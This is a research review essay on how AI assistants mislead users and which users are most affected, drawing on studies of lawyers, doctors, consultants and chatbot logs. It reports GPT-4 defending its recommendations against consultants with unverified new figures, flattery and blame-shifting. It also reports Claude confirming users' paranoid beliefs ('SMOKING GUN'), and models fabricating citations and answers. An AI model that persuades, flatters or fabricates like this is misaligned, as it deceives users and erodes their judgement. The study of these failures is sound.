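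Lawyers can still be misled when they pay for a specialist tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Pfefferkorn reports in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that many of the lawyers who got into trouble did not know that AI tools can be wrong. They knew the law but little about AI, and often had heavy caseloads.

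*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the database, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The total was 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

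It is tempting to conclude that lay people are worse at catching invented citations, since they account for 60% of these entries. But nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. If lawyers wrote 80 of every 100 AI-assisted filings, then self-represented people had about six times as many incidents per filing as lawyers did. If lawyers wrote only 20 of every 100, lawyers had more than two and a half times as many incidents per filing. The two rates are equal when lawyers write about 40% of AI-assisted filings:

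587 / (587 + 885) ≈ 0.40

Even a reliable count of AI-assisted filings would not show who is most exposed, because the database, like other incident counts, misses errors that nobody caught. A careless litigant is more likely to appear in it if the opponent checks every citation.

The mix of lawyers and self-represented people can vary a lot between countries. In Canada, self-represented people account for 83% of the decisions examined, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). This may be because more Canadians go to court alone, or because Canadian courts write about such errors in different circumstances, so the figure is weak evidence that Canadian lawyers are more careful than American ones.

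Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers' AI errors, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the 129 firms and other employers involved were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. This doesn't show that lawyers in small practices are easier to mislead. She notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so 90% may not be far above their share of lawyers. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before a brief is filed, which would keep errors out of court even if their lawyers are just as easy to mislead.

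Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, but some of it is probably due to delays in finding cases, because he keeps adding older ones. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those cases must date from before the fourth quarter, which has only 117. The figures for recent quarters are therefore likely to rise.

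Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but that judgement also depends on a total that nobody has. The database is good evidence that trained professionals submit invented material, even after years of publicity about the danger, but we cannot use it to rank them against anyone else.

### When help makes the best readers worse

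Software can also lower an expert's accuracy without giving her a false answer. Computer-aided detection programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for a reader to examine. In a 2013 study by Povyakalo and colleagues, 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without the software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, according to *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026).

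One plausible explanation is that when the software left an area unmarked, readers took this as reassurance and moved on. Cancers that are hard for people to see may also be hard for the software to detect. Weaker readers would probably have missed these cancers anyway, so a missing mark is more likely to harm the performance of stronger readers, who would have found the cancer on their own.

This finding is some of the most direct support for the claim that skill can increase the danger, because it looks at the best readers among people doing the same job. But it is based on six people. If the researchers ranked readers by their unaided results, chance may also explain part of the fall, since some people who come top in one round partly through luck tend to do a little worse in the next, whatever tools they use. The software was also much simpler than a chatbot, which can answer questions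 and give reasons.

Requarth thinks chatbots can redirect an expert's attention in a similar way. A neuroscientist colleague told him that she asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals but isn't worried about its influence, because her mind is active and she doesn't feel bound by the comments. Requarth grants that she can probably tell when a comment gets the science wrong, but he worries that each comment draws her attention to some problem in the draft, whether or not she accepts the proposed solution. She could reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions than she started with.

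If Requarth is right, studies that count accepted suggestions will miss part of the effect. The change isn't always harmful, since a comment may draw attention to a real weakness. It becomes epistemic harm if the expert spends her time on a minor issue and overlooks a serious one. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to look for such shifts, so the worry is reasonable but has little direct evidence.

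### Arguing with the model

An expert who does notice a problem will often ask the assistant about it. Randazzo and colleagues studied these exchanges between GPT-4 and consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who were using it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants, about 60 each. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 may be the ones who tried to validate the model's output.

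When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of arguments, including claims of credibility and more references to what "we" had found. Some replies called the consultant's assessment correct but continued to defend the original answer. Others blamed the confusion on data the consultant had supposedly failed to provide.

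Professionals used to working with competent colleagues are especially likely to be misled when a language model answers an objection with new figures. If a junior analyst did this, the manager could usually assume that the analyst had gone back to the data. A language model can generate new figures without checking any data. A consultant who objects to a model's recommendation may then treat the new figures as further evidence for it, although they come from the same source as the claim in doubt. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had a similar problem when they asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases it had invented.

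Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, concludes that the whole approach of relying on a human to check AI output is compromised. Her conclusion goes beyond what the published accounts of the experiment show. They describe GPT-4's replies in detail, and Walsh reports that it defended wrong suggestions as well as right ones, but they don't give the number of consultants who gave up a correct objection. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* summarizes the work and says only that the flood of data "could" overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement.

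That missing figure matters because the model's persistence is sometimes justified. If the consultant is wrong and the model is right, she improves her answer by changing her mind, even after a long argument. To show harm, researchers would need to know who was right before and after each dispute. They would also need a comparison group that checked the recommendation outside the chat.

The experiment also used an older model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Newer models may respond to objections quite differently, and a sycophantic model would cause the opposite problem by agreeing with mistaken objections. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to count a conversation with a model as a check on its answers, even when an expert asks the questions.

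### Misjudging what AI does to one's own work

Professionals can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a trial run by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026).

The trial involved 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. They worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, so both the work and the software were familiar to them. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which recreates most of a web browser engine in the programming language JavaScript.

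The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, but their own estimates of its effect on their time were too favourable by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly 20%. Outside experts overestimated the benefit too. METR considered whether to emphasise the slowdown or the gap between expectation and effect when it published the results (METR, 2025). The gap matters more here because it means that a skilled person can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

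The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. When they could use AI, those ten took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

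METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two hours with AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people choosier. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

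It is much less clear whether the misjudgement has also disappeared. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their output. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Reported gains in the value of the work were smaller, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times on three versions of the question. This difference makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard nobody strictly needed.

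METR did not time the respondents' work, so the survey cannot show how wrong they were, but there are hints of exaggeration. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may have become more accurate or overcorrected.

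A false belief about productivity is different from accepting a wrong answer, because the code may be good even if it took longer to write. But people who overestimate how much an assistant helps will probably use it more, including on tasks it does badly, so they will be exposed to more errors even if they are no more likely to accept each one.

METR's 2025 trial included no beginners, so it cannot show that experience makes people worse at judging AI's effect on their work. Requarth describes an older experiment, without AI, that compared experienced people with beginners. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied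 it and credited their professional judgement. In that study, experience seemed to make people less willing or less able to recognise the influence.

### Good advice left unused

Experts can also make mistakes by ignoring an assistant that is right. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that experts discount advice from algorithms. The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that doctors may do the same with language models.

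The trial involved 50 American physicians, 26 of them fully qualified specialists and 24 still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources such as reference works, and half could also use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained about an eighth of the advantage it seemed to offer.

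The same doctor can follow bad advice on a case where she has no firm view and ignore good advice that conflicts with a diagnosis she is sure of. This could reconcile the previous finding with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians followed an AI too readily, but neither trial tested the explanation directly.

The form of the advice also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

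| Advice from GPT-4 | How often the advice was right | Gain over radiologists without AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

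Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. This is plausible, since a radiologist can compare each step with what she knows. The reasoning may also make her more willing to accept a correct diagnosis she would otherwise have dismissed.

Some of the advantage may come from the step-by-step advice being right slightly more often, on 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis. That one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the two groups of radiologists. The physicians studied by Xu and colleagues gained no such advantage from written explanations. But those explanations were for another system's diagnosis, whereas here GPT-4 explained its own, so the reasoning may have been a better guide to whether the answer was right.

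Under-reliance may only partly explain why the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained so little. They had to question the language model themselves, and a vague question can produce a poor answer. Qazi and colleagues, by contrast, gave their physicians ready-made recommendations. In Goh's trial, some doctors with access to the model may have under-relied on it by rejecting a correct diagnosis, while others may never have obtained one to rely on.

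## Does confidence in one's own judgement, or familiarity with AI, protect a user?

The doctors and consultants described above differed in how much they knew and in how sure they were of their answers. A doctor who is certain of a diagnosis has a reason to stand by it when an assistant contradicts her. She may also be confident that she would notice an assistant's mistakes, which could make her less likely to check for them. AI literacy is a separate matter. A programmer may understand how a language model produces text without being able to tell whether its advice about his knee is sound.

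### Being sure of an answer

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people respond when an AI argues against an answer they have already given. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

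| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each conversation | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Share who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | 95% if the AI had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, 61% if never |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 23% | 90% if always right, 88% if half the time, 89% if never |
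| 3 | 420 students | For some | 95% | With feedback, 67% if always right and 21% if never; without feedback, 38% and 48% |
| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 90% if always right, 55% if half the time |

The switching rates cover only people who talked to an AI. Some participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead, and some in the fourth talked to another person. Hints changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for conversations.

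Without feedback, participants did not learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. In the second experiment, an AI that had just argued for four wrong answers was as persuasive as one that had argued for four right ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it only when someone shows them the errors.

Without feedback, the AI changed 89% of the answers that participants held with little confidence, but only 44% of those they were almost certain about. To see whether confidence protected right and wrong answers equally, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant. They estimated how often the AI would change an answer at different levels of confidence.

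| Participant's first answer | AI's success if the participant was 50% confident | AI's success if the participant was 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence mostly protected right answers, whereas plain stubbornness would have protected wrong ones as well. The small drop for wrong answers could be chance. A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, so they have an argument to set against the AI's. In that case, much of the protection comes from knowledge, and confidence is partly a sign of it. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of knowledge.

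The protection was also far from complete. Even at 90% confidence, the AI talked people out of a right answer more often than not. Confidence was also a poor sign of accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so that figure would be lower in most everyday situations. But a user can't tell from confidence alone whether a question is one of those.

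These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers told the AI to defend its assigned answer as persuasively as it could and didn't pay participants for being right. The comparison between confident and unconfident people is more useful than the rates.

The experiments provide less evidence about experienced users whose mistakes an assistant confirms. In half of the first four conversations, the AI agreed with the participant. In the third experiment, people's confidence in their answers fell by about 8 points when the AI agreed with them. But they had started out nearly certain, so their confidence had little room to rise. The researchers had also picked the answers each person was most sure of, and such ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. The result is therefore weak evidence against the worry that agreement entrenches errors.

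### Self-rated expertise and a taste for hard thinking

Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher were slightly more confident and slightly more accurate on questions in that subject, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40 across the three subjects). In probability, they were a little easier to persuade, though this could be due to chance because the study ran several tests. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may help less than a willingness to think carefully about the argument.

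I think the experiments suggest only that calling oneself knowledgeable adds little protection once confidence in the particular answer is similar. They do not show that a physicist is as easy to fool about physics as anyone else. The researchers chose each person's five questions by that person's own confidence, so people who knew a lot of physics argued about questions on which they felt about as sure as people who knew very little. If expertise protects people by giving them more answers they are rightly sure of, this design removes most of that benefit before the conversation begins. Also, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

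People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking more, were slightly harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of need for cognition, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and someone who enjoys effortful thinking more than about 84% of people do. Feedback made far more difference, lowering the always-wrong assistant's success rate by 27 points in the third experiment.

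*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) may help explain why the effect is so small. Shaw and Nave study "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own reasoning. In the first of their three experiments, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

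About two thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both figures for those with access include the many puzzles on which they never consulted it.

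When people did ask and the AI was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That doesn't mean the AI misled four in five of them, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Overall, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. Since participants asked on only 52.8% of the puzzles where the AI was wrong, and its answer could not have affected them on the others, the fall on the puzzles where they asked was about 27 points:

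(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27

Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored well on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to adopt a wrong answer after asking the AI for it. Each standard deviation increase in score came with 77% lower odds of doing so. This is partly because people who reason well can solve more of these puzzles unaided.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking, got more puzzles right when the AI was wrong, but apparently for a different reason. They consulted it less. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with 35% lower odds of consulting it. Once they had asked, they were not clearly better at rejecting its wrong answers (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51). Need for cognition may therefore lower exposure to wrong answers more than susceptibility to them, because people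 who enjoy a puzzle are more inclined to solve it themselves. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to talk to the advisor, so they could not protect themselves this way.

### Confidence that comes from the assistant

Confidence in an answer helps protect a user only if she had it before she asked. An assistant can also make her confident, which makes her less likely to question its answer.

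In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to AI finished with an average confidence of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy was also about 5 points higher. But the AI was wrong about half the time, so they solved only roughly 51% of the puzzles overall. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without AI. People who had received more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident than people who had received fewer.

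A much weaker assistant produced a much larger gap. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so a language model trained on online text was likely to make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

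In the third of their five experiments, the researchers also asked for a confidence rating after every question. These are the results for people who earned nothing extra for right answers:

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28% | 10% |
| "I don't know", or no answer | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong answers (calculated) | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |

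Without AI, people's confidence was close to their accuracy. The match is rough, because people also rated their confidence on questions they had declined to answer, but they had a fair idea of how little they knew. With AI available, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 66 points. The share of right answers also fell by 18 points, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

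Accuracy improved a little when participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI got 17% right instead of 10%, and asked for advice slightly less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44. But their confidence hardly changed, at 73.5. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone asked for it, as it does at the top of many search results. The share of "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1% when there was no money at stake.

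Someone whose assistant has usually been right may reasonably be 76% confident in its next answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues chose their questions so that this confidence would be misplaced. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people end up confidently wrong in ordinary life. It does show that people who start with a fairly accurate sense of their own ignorance can lose it when an assistant gives them a wrong answer.

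A user should therefore note how sure she is before she asks. If she was unsure then but feels certain after reading the reply, her certainty comes from the reply, so she can't use it to check the reply.

### Expecting to notice an error

Many people who use assistants for serious work would say they watch for mistakes. None of the researchers discussed so far in this section asked participants how likely they were to notice an AI's error, so there is no direct test of whether such people are right, and the indirect evidence is mostly discouraging.

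Users who correctly believe they can spot an assistant's mistakes may still be swayed by the next one. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants received no feedback, yet they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). They still followed both equally often. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. That conversation covered the questions they felt least sure about, so they had little to put in place of the AI's argument.

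People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people asked whether they would rather complete a task alone or with AI chose AI for 33% of tasks, but people given the tasks to do used it on 47%. For easy versions of the tasks, some as simple as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The paper reports no evidence that AI saved people time or effort on these easy tasks. A person who believes she consults an assistant only when she needs to may therefore underestimate her exposure.

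People also commonly misjudge the results of using AI. METR's developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found a similar error in people solving logic problems. They gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5 right answers. The participants with ChatGPT averaged 13.0, but thought they had got 16.5 right.

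Much of the participants' overconfidence may have been misplaced confidence in ChatGPT rather than vanity. They guessed that ChatGPT working alone would have solved nearly 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. They overestimated its score by about 4 points and their own assisted score by about 3.5, and they thought they had done slightly worse than it would have done alone. Fifty-nine percent described using it in a way that the researchers classed as high trust, typically copying in the question and accepting the answer.

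They also didn't have a good sense of which answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. With a difference that small, a person who checks only the answers she feels unsure about will leave many wrong ones unchecked.

People who overrate their own ability may also dismiss good advice when it contradicts them. Gaole He and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI's advice. This fits with experts ignoring correct suggestions, and it is a reason not to treat self-confidence as a single trait that makes people easier to mislead.

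A 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues points to the same distinction. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported thinking more critically when they used AI for it, while those who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically. These are self-reports, which *The efficiency-gain illusion* shows can be unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because people who are confident they can do a task have something to compare with the AI's answer, and confidence in the AI makes that comparison seem unnecessary.

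### Does it help to know about AI?

Users who know that language models invent facts should be harder to mislead than those who don't, because people can't easily guard against errors they don't know are possible. Many of the lawyers who filed invented citations did not know that AI tools could be wrong. It is much less clear whether knowing more than this basic fact protects users further.

Fernandes and colleagues had participants rate their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. They report that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but only the results for technical understanding support this. Technical understanding had a correlation of 0.21 with overestimating one's score, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. The correlations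 for critical appraisal (0.10) and practical application (0.05) could easily be due to chance.

Even the 0.21 may reflect a habit of generous self-rating. Participants estimated their score and then rated their technical knowledge, so anyone inclined to think well of themselves would come out high on both. None of the three parts of the questionnaire was related to how well people did, or to how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, the skill that matters more for catching an AI's mistakes. The result suggests that people who consider themselves technically knowledgeable get no visible benefit from that knowledge on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at using it.

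Fernandes and colleagues later replicated their findings with 452 people. Robin Welsch, one of Fernandes's co-authors, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. A user can know what a neural network is and still be unable to judge whether a particular answer is right.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people who rated their chatbot literacy higher did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The results may differ because these participants could look for the answer elsewhere if they distrusted the chatbot, whereas those in the law school test had only ChatGPT and their own reasoning. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have told the law school participants where the mistakes were.

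Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person. Some participants looked up everything, including correct answers, and others looked up nothing. How much they already trusted chatbots mattered more than anything about the particular answer. People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. Six questions are too few to justify preferring chatbots to search engines, but the study does show that people who try to check an answer may still get it wrong.

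All of this evidence relies on self-reports, which is a serious weakness because self-rated and tested AI literacy matched poorly in the studies that Verí pooled. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports the same problem among students who completed a science task with a language model. Their ratings of their own skill with generative AI predicted neither how they used the model nor how well they did. A user's claim to be good with AI is therefore almost no evidence of actual skill.

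### Are people who welcome AI misled more?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI, while Fernandes and colleagues found that technically knowledgeable people are the ones who overrate their results. The first finding is about who wants to use AI, and the second is about how well people judge their performance after using it, so beginners could be keener on AI even if self-described experts are more pleased with the results.

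People who are receptive to AI ask it more questions, so they are exposed to more wrong answers. Whether they also accept a larger share of those answers probably depends on how much they trust what it tells them.

Trust in AI is more strongly linked to being misled than confidence or AI literacy is. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with 64% higher odds of consulting the AI and about 3.5 times the odds of adopting its answer when it was wrong. Because trusting users consulted the AI more often, they also saw more of its errors. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across Shaw and Nave's studies. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people with more general trust in chatbots were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

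The effect of trust on behaviour may be smaller than it appears, because Shaw and Nave waited until after the puzzles to ask people how much they trusted AI. Someone who had just used the AI on every puzzle, and thought it had gone well, might have reported more trust as a result.

People with low AI literacy are probably misled more if they are receptive to AI because they trust it more, but if they are receptive because it is new or convenient, they may just use it more. To find out which, researchers would need to test people's knowledge of AI and measure their trust in it before giving them wrong answers.

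### Age

There is little evidence for or against the common assumption that older users are easier to mislead. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the lower detection rate among people aged 35 and over could partly reflect education or occupation, and that group includes both 36-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of age. Their students averaged about 21 years old and their online participants about 37, but the online experiment also used a different model, a different way of choosing questions and paid volunteers.

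Shaw and Nave's results give some reason to expect older people to accept a larger share of an AI's wrong answers. People who did badly on their timed reasoning test were more likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers, and average scores on such tests fall with age. But the puzzles depended on quick abstract reasoning. On a question about pensions or a long-standing illness, a 70-year-old may have decades of knowledge that helps them spot a wrong answer a 25-year-old would have no reason to doubt. And if older people consult assistants less often, they will receive fewer wrong answers, even if they accept a larger share of them.

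## Are emotionally vulnerable users misled more often?

A man whose wife has just left him may ask an assistant whether she ever loved him. The assistant has no way of knowing, but it may answer confidently, and he may be too upset to doubt it. The available records suggest that such conversations are more common among people who are distressed, ill or isolated than among other users. It is less clear that their distress is the cause, and vulnerable users probably account for a small share of all cases in which an assistant misleads someone.

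### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence is an analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. They then used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the remaining conversations on seven scales, each from "none" to "severe".

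The reality distortion potential scale is the most relevant to being misled, because it concerns the user's beliefs. Two related scales, for value judgements and actions, cover moral judgements and decisions that the user hands over to the AI. The researchers call all three "disempowerment potential". The remaining scales cover what they call amplifying factors, such as vulnerability, which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

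| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | How often severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | AI leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | AI validates a questionable belief | AI confirms a delusion or fabricates information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | User occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | User regularly lets the AI decide right and wrong | User hands over moral judgement altogether | 1 in 2,100 |
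| Action distortion potential | User asks for direction on minor decisions | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | Some stress, but good coping and support | Acute distress or major disruption | Acute crisis or immediate danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | Comfortable, pleasant routines | AI takes the place of a relationship | User's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
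| Reliance and dependency | Habitual checking with the AI | Difficulty functioning without it | Inability to function without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | User defers to the AI on particular subjects | User regularly ranks its judgement above their own | User submits to it completely | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Vulnerability was much more common. Opus rated it moderate or severe in 31,222 conversations, or about 1 in 48.

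The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development. (Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%, without explaining the difference.)

The first model was meant to filter out technical conversations, so most exchanges about software were probably never rated on the seven scales. The low figure for software therefore doesn't show that assistants rarely mislead programmers. The study can compare people in crisis with people who are coping, mostly on personal matters, but not with confident professionals at work.

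When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already suspected. The next most common fault was false precision, such as a definite answer to a question nobody could settle. Claude seldom made things up. Some users described ordinary coincidences as evidence of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which a user can rarely check. In most of these conversations, the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the claims grew.

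But vulnerable users do not always receive bad answers. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of people with severe health worries who repeatedly asked the same medical questions. Many received consistent medical information, and Claude often pointed out that they were seeking reassurance.

### How good were the ratings?

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus matched the person exactly on 74.3% of them and came within one level on 96.3%. The 96.3% is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every correct label except "severe". Only one person did the labelling, so the check does not show how often two people would agree.

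Fifty conversations, chosen to include plenty of severe ones, are far too few to test a rare label, because they can't rule out a 1% error rate. If Opus had wrongly given the severe label for reality distortion to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it rated, those errors alone would have produced about 1,100 severe cases, nearly as many as it found.

Such errors can be large. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a different model to search chat logs for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. They read all 133 messages it flagged and confirmed only 82. The model did better on suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81.

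Mistakes in the other direction are also likely. When Sharma and colleagues tested their screening model on 5,000 conversations, it excluded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The percentages are therefore rough estimates. A comparison between vulnerable users and others could still be sound if errors are equally common in both groups. They may not be if a model is more likely to rate a reply as harmful when the user is distressed.

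### Signs of actual harm

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common as users' vulnerability increased. It also broadly became more common as attachment, reliance and authority projection increased.

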